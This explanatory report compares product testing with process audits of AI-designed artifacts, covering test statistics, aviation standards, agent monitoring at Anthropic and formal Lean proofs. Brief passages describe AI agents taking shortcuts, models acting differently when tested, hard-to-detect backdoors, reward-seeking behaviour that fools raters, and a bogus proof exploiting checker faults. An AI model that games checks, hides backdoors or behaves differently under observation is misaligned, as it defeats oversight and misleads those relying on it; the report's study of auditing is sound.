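# When testing the product is enough and when the AI design process must be audited

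## Two ways to check what an AI has designed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose drug molecules, write software and do much of the work of building other AI systems. The people who receive this work usually see only the finished product and a set of test results, and decide from these whether to use it. They could also examine how the AI and the people directing it made the product, but that takes longer and requires access that companies are often reluctant to give.

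Test results can be accurate and still leave out important facts about how a product was designed and tested. Suppose a drug company receives a molecule that an AI system proposed, with laboratory results showing that it binds to its target protein and leaves cultured cells unharmed. The company does not know how many molecules failed before this one. A bank that receives a program for calculating interest, with a note that it passed all 400 of its tests, does not know who wrote the tests. An AI company may receive a new language model with scores showing that it answers questions well and refuses dangerous requests. If an AI system wrote most of the training code, the company may not know what the training data contained.

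In this report, the artifact is the finished product, such as a molecule, a program, a trained model or a mathematical proof. The designer is the AI system that produced it, together with any people directing that system. The specification states what the artifact is supposed to do and not do. It might be two pages of formulas for the interest program, but nobody has written a complete one for a general-purpose language model. A product test is any check that uses only the finished artifact, whether the tester runs it, measures it or takes it apart. A process audit examines how the designer made the artifact.

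### What a product test can establish

The simplest product test needs an artifact, some inputs and a specification to compare the outputs with. Computer scientists call this black-box access, because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. The test shows how one particular artifact behaved on those inputs under those conditions.

Testing the model gives narrow but solid evidence. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an auditor can attribute evidence from queries definitively to the system that answered them, which is not true of other kinds of evidence. A document about training, for example, may describe an earlier version. Black-box testing also lets the company keep its trade secrets, and the same test still works after the company changes its training method. For these reasons, Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum that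 any auditor should get. They also acknowledge that it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

A tester with white-box access to a trained model can also read its weights (the numbers set by training), watch the intermediate values it computes as it runs, and train it further to see whether dormant abilities emerge. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes this as much stronger scrutiny than asking questions and reading answers. It still counts as a product test here because the tester works from the finished model alone.

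Reading source code can be either a product test or a process audit. Reading the interest program's code is a product test because that code is the artifact, while reading the language model's training code is a process audit because that code is part of how the designer made the model.

### What a process audit can examine

Auditing predates AI and applies well beyond it. Cen and Alur define an audit as a systematic assessment of an organisation, a system or a process, and one of their examples is fair trade certification. No laboratory test of a coffee bean can establish that the grower received a fair price. Some requirements concern how a product is made and leave no trace in it. In other cases the trace exists but is hard to find, which is one reason medicine manufacturers work under the rule that nobody can test quality into a product.

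Such an audit needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers methods, code, documentation, data, deployment plans and the findings of the company's own evaluations. An auditor of AI-designed work would want at least the following.

- Training data. The auditor can look for bias, for material that should not be there, and for the test questions themselves, which would make a good score meaningless.
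- Instructions. These are what people actually asked the AI for. If the request left out a requirement, the artifact may meet the request and still fail the specification.
- Agent logs. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own, and its log records the commands it ran and the results it got. An auditor can see there whether the agent solved the problem or took a shortcut.
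- Rejected attempts. Suppose a useless molecule has a 1 in 100 chance of passing a laboratory screen by luck. A designer that tries 200 useless molecules has about an 87% chance of finding at least one that passes, and its test report will look just like the report on a molecule that worked first time.
- Build steps. These connect the source that an auditor reads to the artifact that a customer receives. Without a record of them, the two may differ.
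- The understanding of the people in charge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose to test this directly, in interviews where those responsible for a piece of AI-made work must explain it.

The audit produces a conclusion about causes. The auditor may find that the training data included the test questions, that an agent skipped a step, or that nobody involved can explain a design decision. Audit findings can give reasons to expect a flaw or to trust a test result more, but they do not establish that the artifact works, because a careful team with complete records can still deliver a molecule that does nothing for patients.

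A good product also doesn't show that the process was good. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) covers 240 trials of AI agents on business tasks and checks both the final state and the steps along the way. The final numbers were correct in 175 runs, but the evaluator detected some other deviation in 162 of them. A broader set of seven checks on the final state did not help much, since 151 of the 164 runs that passed all seven still broke a rule about the steps. Inferring from the right answer that the agent had followed the procedure would therefore have been wrong about nine times in ten. It is less clear how much this matters, because the paper leaves each field to judge how serious a deviation is, and some of the broken rules may have been harmless formalities.

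Researchers disagree about how much of the process an auditor needs to see. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole training pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems cannot be tailored to the details of each. Casper and colleagues want more access when the stakes require more scrutiny, because it lets an auditor trace a problem back to the dataset or decision that caused it. Companies also have an interest in the answer. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

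In autumn 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. AP (2026) reported its main finding, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was checking the pace of research and not the soundness of any one model, but readers of a similarly redacted audit of a model's design would also have to take the auditor's word for much of it, whereas anyone with access to the model can repeat a product test.

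### How much of the design work AI now does

When people wrote nearly all the code and ran nearly all the experiments, somebody usually knew how something was made, whether or not an auditor asked. It is no longer safe to assume this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to figures collected by Bodkin and colleagues.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But the amount of checking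 needed depends on quantity, since somebody or something has to review every line.

Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues quote this definition and point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work. Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), reports that the share was 1% in March. By August, AI was collaborating with people on more than 90% of the research, though no measured part of the work was fully autonomous.

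The 26% figure deserves some caution because Claude did much of the measuring itself. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a six-step scale from the research group Epoch AI. The figure could be too high or too low, but a rise from 1% to 26% in five months is too large for grading error alone to explain.

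It is hard for people to follow all the activity behind these percentages. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters. Software screens each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, IT之家 reports, and roughly 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, says he already barely looks at raw code. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to internal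 processes, systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have.

The figures also matter because one designer's artifact is often used to make another. Training code, for example, is an artifact with its own tests, but it is also part of the process that produces a language model. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws passed from such code into a trained model are expensive to fix, because the company has to retrain the model, and may be impossible to detect in the model itself.

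### Four reasons a product test can miss a flaw

Sometimes the tester misses a fault by running too few trials. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials. In a service that handles a million requests a day, the same fault will occur about a hundred times daily. Running more trials fully solves this problem, provided that the tester can run enough of them and that they resemble real use.

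More trials help far less when the tests are not independent of the designer. Suppose the AI that wrote the bank's program misread the rounding rule and then wrote the 400 tests from the same misreading. The program would pass all 400, and it would also pass 4,000 tests written the same way. This is a shared error, a mistake common to the designer and its checker. Independence can also fail because the designer has seen the tests. Casper and colleagues note that developers who know what an auditor will ask can adjust a model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. The usual protection is a held-out test, one that played no part in designing or selecting the artifact.

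When AI both designs a product and checks it, it is hard to judge how independent the check is. Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code, and a retrospective analysis found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. But Anthropic attributes those bugs to its human engineers, so the result is little evidence of how well Claude catches the mistakes that Claude tends to make.

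A flaw may also appear only under a rare condition. The interest program might go wrong only on 29 February, and a tester who tries a million transactions dated in March will not find the fault. Hidden behaviour is behaviour that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. It can be accidental, as in the leap-year case. If someone deliberately built it in to occur under a particular condition, it is a backdoor, and the condition is called the trigger. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones are relevant, and Casper and colleagues describe black-box methods as unreliable for finding backdoors. A tester might find an accidental fault by luck, but someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester is likely to try.

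Finally, people may use the artifact in circumstances that the tests did not include. The molecule that left cultured cells unharmed goes to elderly patients who take five other medicines. The bank's program has to handle a negative interest rate, and a customer connects the language model to a payment system. The test results remain true in all these cases, but they do not cover the new circumstances, which may be the most ordinary part of the artifact's use. A tester can try out situations that have not yet arisen, but only those that someone has thought of. Casper and colleagues observe that auditors who do not know how a company will deploy its system are poorly placed to think of such situations.

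## What a passed test shows and what it leaves open

A clean set of test results limits how often an artifact can be failing, and a short calculation gives the limit. Suppose that a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets. It handles one input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a tester sees at least one failure is whatever remains:

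P(at least one failure in n trials) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Usually the tester has seen no failures and does not know the failure rate p, but can work out how large p could be before a clean result becomes surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

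After 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. That is good enough for many purposes, but a service used a million times a day could still fail 3,000 times daily. The bank's 400 passed tests would support a weaker claim, even if someone independent had written them.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be | Failures a day in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
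| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 95% describes the method, not any one program. A program that fails at a rate of exactly 3/n will pass all n trials about one time in 20, so a company that tests many bad programs will pass some of them. This matters when a designer submits only its best-scoring candidate.

If a fault affects one input in a million, the formula gives a tester who runs 10,000 tests about a 1% chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million tests. If the program runs in a millisecond and a computer can check its answers, those tests take 50 minutes. If a person has to spend a minute judging each answer, they take about 25 years of full-time work.

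### Why testing cannot establish one failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to meet far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put the usual requirement for life-critical systems at a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Under the rule of three, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to support a claim of one failure per billion hours.

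Running many copies at once shortens the test, but it can still take too long. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

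Butler and Finelli used an earlier experiment on six programs to check whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the faults they had already repaired. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last and takes longer to find. If the trends continued, finding the last bug keeping each program from meeting the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

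Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But testing can't confirm that the failures are independent. Even if the versions failed together once in 100,000 hours, several hundred times as often, a year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. An experiment with 27 versions of one program found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

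Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate (formally, treats all rates as equally likely) and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without a failure and about one chance in a million of running another billion. An observer who is confident about the billion hours must have been nearly confident before the test began, for reasons other than the test.

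Testing is sometimes manageable, as when a system acts rarely and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, at a tenth of a second per test, would need only 16 days of testing to meet their target, but they note that a flight control system takes at least ten inputs a second. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

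### What the calculation assumes

These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use, the trials are independent of one another, and someone recognises any failure that occurs. A tester can break any of these conditions without noticing.

Suppose the bank's program fails on negative interest rates. One real transaction in 1,000 has a negative rate, but only one test in 100,000 does. A tester who runs 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would then conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03%, although the program fails on 0.1% of customers' transactions. More tests of the same kind would eventually expose the fault, but only because a few would happen to include a negative rate. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which further limits what a passed test shows.

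Testers often deliberately choose difficult cases. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the failure rate on those cases is not the rate that users will encounter.

Tests are most obviously not independent when the tester repeats the same case. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, 10,000 runs on one input count as one trial. A set of 1,000 tests made from 50 cases, each reworded 20 times, may count as little more than 50 trials, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 6%.

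Faults can also depend on how long a program has been running. In September 2004 the voice system at an air traffic control centre near Los Angeles failed because a software countdown timer had reached zero. Controllers could not speak to aircraft, the outage disrupted about 800 flights, and on at least five occasions aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, according to the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). The aviation authority knew about the bug and had ordered a restart every 30 days as a stopgap, so the system would presumably have passed a thousand separate one-day tests.

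Testers normally recognise failures by comparing the artifact's behaviour with its specification, but the specification may be wrong. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy wind and slid on water for nine seconds before its software allowed reverse thrust. The aircraft overran the runway and hit an embankment, and one pilot died. The software allowed reverse thrust only when the landing gear on both sides was compressed, which its designers had taken as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The National Research Council observes that the software met its specification flawlessly, so a tester working from that specification would have marked the fatal behaviour as correct.

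If the tester notices only one failure in ten, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 30/n. For a kind of failure that the tester never notices, clean results set no limit on how often it occurs.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably language models give correct answers to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered each of 544 questions six times. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that have different names, wording or layout. From the answers, the researchers estimated how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times.

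The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The table's last column gives what the stricter score would have been if each try had an independent chance of failing, equal to the model's average failure rate.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | Expected if all failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
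| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |

The models did better than they would have if their failures were independent across tries, because the failures cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always got a given question right on every try or wrong on every try. This makes it reliable on most questions, but asking again or taking a majority vote over several answers will do little for the ones it gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes answered correctly.

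Results on one question were a poor predictor of results on similar questions. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together produced only 11. A tester who tried only those three would have had little reason to expect so many failures on the fourth.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning effort helped little there. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

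These numbers don't measure everyday failure rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. Difficult cases are therefore much more common in the set than in ordinary use. People are not perfectly consistent on these questions either. Four people tried each original question, and all four were right on 86 of the 136. But six correct answers out of six are weak evidence that a model is reliable on any single question, since a model that fails it 39% of the time would still have a 1 in 20 chance of getting all six right. The study is better evidence that a high average can hide repeatable failures than of how often a given user will encounter one.

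### Conditions that the tests did not include

A test result can also become outdated while the artifact stays the same. The National Research Council gives the example of a safety system in an industrial plant that may fail at most once in every 1,000 demands. Assuming the plant needs it at most ten times a year, that means one failure a century. If the plant needs it 100 times a year instead, it will fail about once a decade, even though the software hasn't changed and the test report is still accurate. Similarly, the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable until engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where its assumptions about the flight no longer held and the rocket was lost.

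AI systems are especially prone to this kind of drift. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that a system's input data can change over time, that users adapt their behaviour to its outputs, and that people find unplanned uses for it, as they did with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. They conclude that auditors should keep estimating the risk of a violation after release, and that audits must cover the development process as well as the product.

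Other failures need several ordinary things to happen together. In one car, the air bags went off if the radio was on and the driver pressed the brake pedal while a rear window was moving. Engineers caught this by simulating the electronic design, before any car had to go back to the factory. Testing every combination is rarely practical. A program with 40 on-off settings has about a trillion combinations, which would take 35 years to test at 1,000 a second. A civil engineer can test a beam at a few loads and infer how it will behave in between, because physical behaviour is mostly continuous. Software behaviour need not be, so passing two tests does not guarantee that the cases between them will work.

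When a program is widely used, conditions that are rare for any one user occur often across all users. A software flaw is also present in every copy at once, whereas mechanical parts tend to wear out one by one. Between 1990 and 2000, recalls for faulty software affected more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, according to the National Research Council. Long use by many people offers some reassurance, but the Council warns that even several years of use by millions cannot guarantee that a complex program has gone through all its possible internal states.

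Finally, some harm takes longer to appear than any test lasts. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have confirmed this. Detecting the harm to people would have required testing the fuel on a large population for decades, and its public use in effect became that test. Similarly, drug trials can miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear.

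### When people can test, fix and try again

Engineers seldom expect to find every fault before release. They try a design, see what goes wrong and repair it, and Wentworth agrees that this works well in most technical fields. He argues that it stops working when nobody sees the failure, or when the failure does damage that no later version can undo.

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but they also stop the program from reporting others, and eventually the program fails silently. He thinks that training AI models on human ratings has the same weakness, because it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. In one case, a neural network learned to hold a hand in front of a ball so that the hand appeared to human observers to be grasping the ball.

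In another of his examples, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The generator works exactly as requested, and its owner publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The owner would not have been prompted to ask by testing the power output, however many times, and nobody can take the plans back once they are public.

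Wentworth puts the probability that test-and-fix will fail for artificial general intelligence close to 1. His examples support the weaker claim that hidden and irreversible failures can survive the process, but give little indication of how often they do. One reader commented that the essay treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. Training on human ratings removes some problems and hides others, the reader argued, and could still help overall. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the visible problems anyway, for commercial reasons, so extra research on fixing them adds little. A later post, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers whether developers could start with a moderately powerful AI that is more or less under control and move carefully towards one that fully accepts correction. Even its author thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would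 be reckless and would probably fail.

For less extreme systems, a practical answer is to release the product in stages, watch it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and its new version has a fault that affects one request in 10,000. If the company sends 1% of requests to the new version, the fault has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance of appearing within three days. Over those three days, users will have met about three failures, compared with 300 under a full release. A staged release also tests the product in real use, which removes one of the main weaknesses of testing beforehand.

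This works well for the bank, which can go back to the old program and repay the customers it overcharged. It does not work for a company that has published a model's weights, because the company cannot recall downloaded copies. Monitoring also requires someone to recognise the failure, and Vadlamani and colleagues note that for AI systems the correct answer may arrive late or not at all. Even when a fault is known, people may not act on it. At the Los Angeles control centre, the authority had already begun to distribute a repair, but staff did not carry out the 30-day restart, and the backup system failed within a minute of taking over.

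Repairs can introduce new defects. The US Food and Drug Administration found that faulty software caused 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, and that in 192 of those cases the defect was introduced during maintenance. The National Research Council therefore treats a modified system as a new one. Strictly, the tester's count of failure-free trials returns to zero after every repair, although in practice much of the earlier evidence may still be relevant. The Council also thinks that field testing may provide some evidence where only low dependability is required, but will rarely justify high confidence even then.

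### Why aviation standards require evidence about the process

Testing cannot show that flight control software fails as rarely as passengers expect, and nobody can withdraw the software while the aircraft is in the air. Aviation regulators therefore also examine how developers built it. Their main reference is DO-178, a standard that a committee of manufacturers, airlines, academics and certifiers first published in 1982. The 1992 revision, DO-178B, became the usual standard for civil aircraft worldwide, and DO-178C replaced it in 2011.

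The standard classifies software by the effect of its failure, from Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect the aircraft's operation. Developers must produce more evidence for higher levels. Much of this evidence connects one stage of the work to the next. For example, developers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the source code those tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test may be missing, or the code may do something that no requirement calls for.

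Level A uses a particularly demanding measurement called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected it, three tests are enough: both conditions true, then each one false in turn. A decision with ten conditions can take as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination. A customer who had only the finished program could not produce this evidence, because it depends on the requirements, the source code and the test records.

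Evidence about the design process might give some reason for confidence before the first trial, which Littlewood and Strigini found that a clean test run does not provide. The National Research Council accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but finds the correlation too weak to count as evidence of dependability, since even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software. Some certification schemes imply that following their most burdensome procedures gives confidence in fewer than one failure per billion hours, a claim that the Council says has "no scientific basis".

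The Council's strongest evidence from aviation is a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney, which compared software certified at Level A with software certified at Level B. They found no discernible difference in the remaining faults, many of which were serious and relevant to safety. The main requirement that Level A adds is modified condition/decision coverage. In a related survey, 59% of respondents said that it rarely revealed errors, and 12% said that it never did. This counts against one expensive requirement more than against the whole standard, because Level B is already strict and the study didn't include software written outside the standard. The Council acknowledges that aviation software has an excellent safety record, but points out that the record doesn't establish which of the required steps, if any, produced it.

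Microsoft spent many millions of dollars having Windows 2000 certified under the Common Criteria, an international computer security scheme that relied heavily on documents. Windows Server 2003, before it had any such certificate, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities. Microsoft credited steps it had taken during development, such as working out likely attacks in advance and running tools that search code for errors. Those steps were also part of the process, but unlike the certification, they acted directly on the code. Which parts of a process an auditor examines therefore seems to matter a good deal.

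The Council proposes that a developer first state exactly what the system will do, under what conditions and how dependably, and then present whatever evidence supports that claim. Records of the process are still useful, for example to establish that the software in service is the software the testers examined. Ashmore makes the compatible point that where engineers can measure reliability, a developer who merely follows the standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

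For the highest levels of dependability, the Council expects analysis to provide most of the confidence that can be gained at an affordable cost. Analysis means reasoning about the code itself, including by mathematical proof. A proof can cover every input, including those no tester would think to try.

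## Proofs and programs that can be checked without trusting their author

A formal proof is a mathematical proof with enough detail for a computer to check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes the check as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs.

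To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first states that for any whole numbers a and b, there is a whole number c such that 2a + 2b = 2c. The author then writes a proof that sets c to a + b and cites the rule that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean passes the statement and proof to its kernel, a small program that checks that the rule exists, that it applies to these expressions and that the result matches the statement. If the author had set c to a + b + 1, the kernel would have rejected the proof. The kernel is a trusted checker, meaning that people who trust it do not have to trust the proof's author.

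The kernel checks a proof the same way even if its author is dishonest or found it by guessing. The number of failed attempts doesn't matter either because, unlike a useless molecule in a laboratory screen, a false theorem can't pass a sound checker by luck. If the theorem is about all pairs of whole numbers, one accepted proof covers every pair. A process audit might explain how the author found the proof, but it would not make the theorem any more certain.

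### Two proofs too long for anyone to read

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, one reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. The published version is 129 pages long.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the community library of Lean mathematics it builds on. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has 500,000 lines.

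The agents' work was often untidy. In the first attempts they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating, though about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from Claude's reasoning. In one, Claude misremembers a number and corrects itself, and in another it drops a planned argument after a second agent points out a mistake. Anthropic has not verified the mathematics in these excerpts, and the theorem does not depend on it. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents usually checked one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, which saved effort by catching several false ones early, but the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false statement.

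The second case is an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and the classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a formal version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

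The work exposed mistakes in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typographical errors or missing assumptions, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one. The mistakes were published even though the original authors were experts with no evident reason to deceive anyone.

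### What people still have to read

Lean establishes that a proof proves its statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the intended theorem, and this is easy to get wrong. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

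A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would qualify. The statement would be true because there would be no cases to check, and Lean would accept a very short proof. Anthropic guarded against such slips in the Fermat proof with a program that compared the proof's statement of the theorem with the one already in Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked carefully.

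Axiom had no such short statement to compare. Its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, such as leaving out one of the 26 groups, because the theorem would then be false and the kernel would reject any proof of it. But it is little evidence against a definition that lets in too much, because that would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

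Sometimes the checked theorem is not the main one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the Lean code beside the paper could easily have assumed that it proved the main theorem.

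The written argument can also differ from the checked one. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. It came with a formal proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch does not undermine the theorem if its Lean statement is right, but it means that the kernel's check gives no assurance about the written argument, which other mathematicians will read and build on.

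Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no method can faithfully translate every mathematical text. A faithful translation must resolve the ambiguities in the prose, and they show that this is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. A mathematician can still compare one theorem with its translation, which is usually much less work than comparing the proofs.

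A reader also has to look at the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short bogus proof of the same theorem, which Lean marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the mathematical definition of one text-handling function gave one answer and its compiled code gave another. The two answers contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. But the trick required a fourth axiom, in effect that the compiled code is right, so anyone who ran Lean's command for listing axioms would have seen it and had reason to be suspicious.

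### When the checker has a fault

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof made with AI assistance. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker by a different programmer.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated fault, and the disproof exploited both faults. Running a third checker, lean4lean, would not have revealed the kernel's fault, because lean4lean's programmer had carried that part of the design over from the kernel. The Lean team pushed a fix within an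 hour of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

Lawrence Paulson (2026), who has worked on rival proof systems, was pessimistic about second checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel missed, and compared them to a spare car towed behind the first that also breaks down. De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers this. An OpenAI researcher had used a security-focused AI to look for further mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every mistake the AI found. Two checkers can still both fail, but an attacker would need a fault in each. Lean (2026) therefore advises anyone who might receive malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date too.

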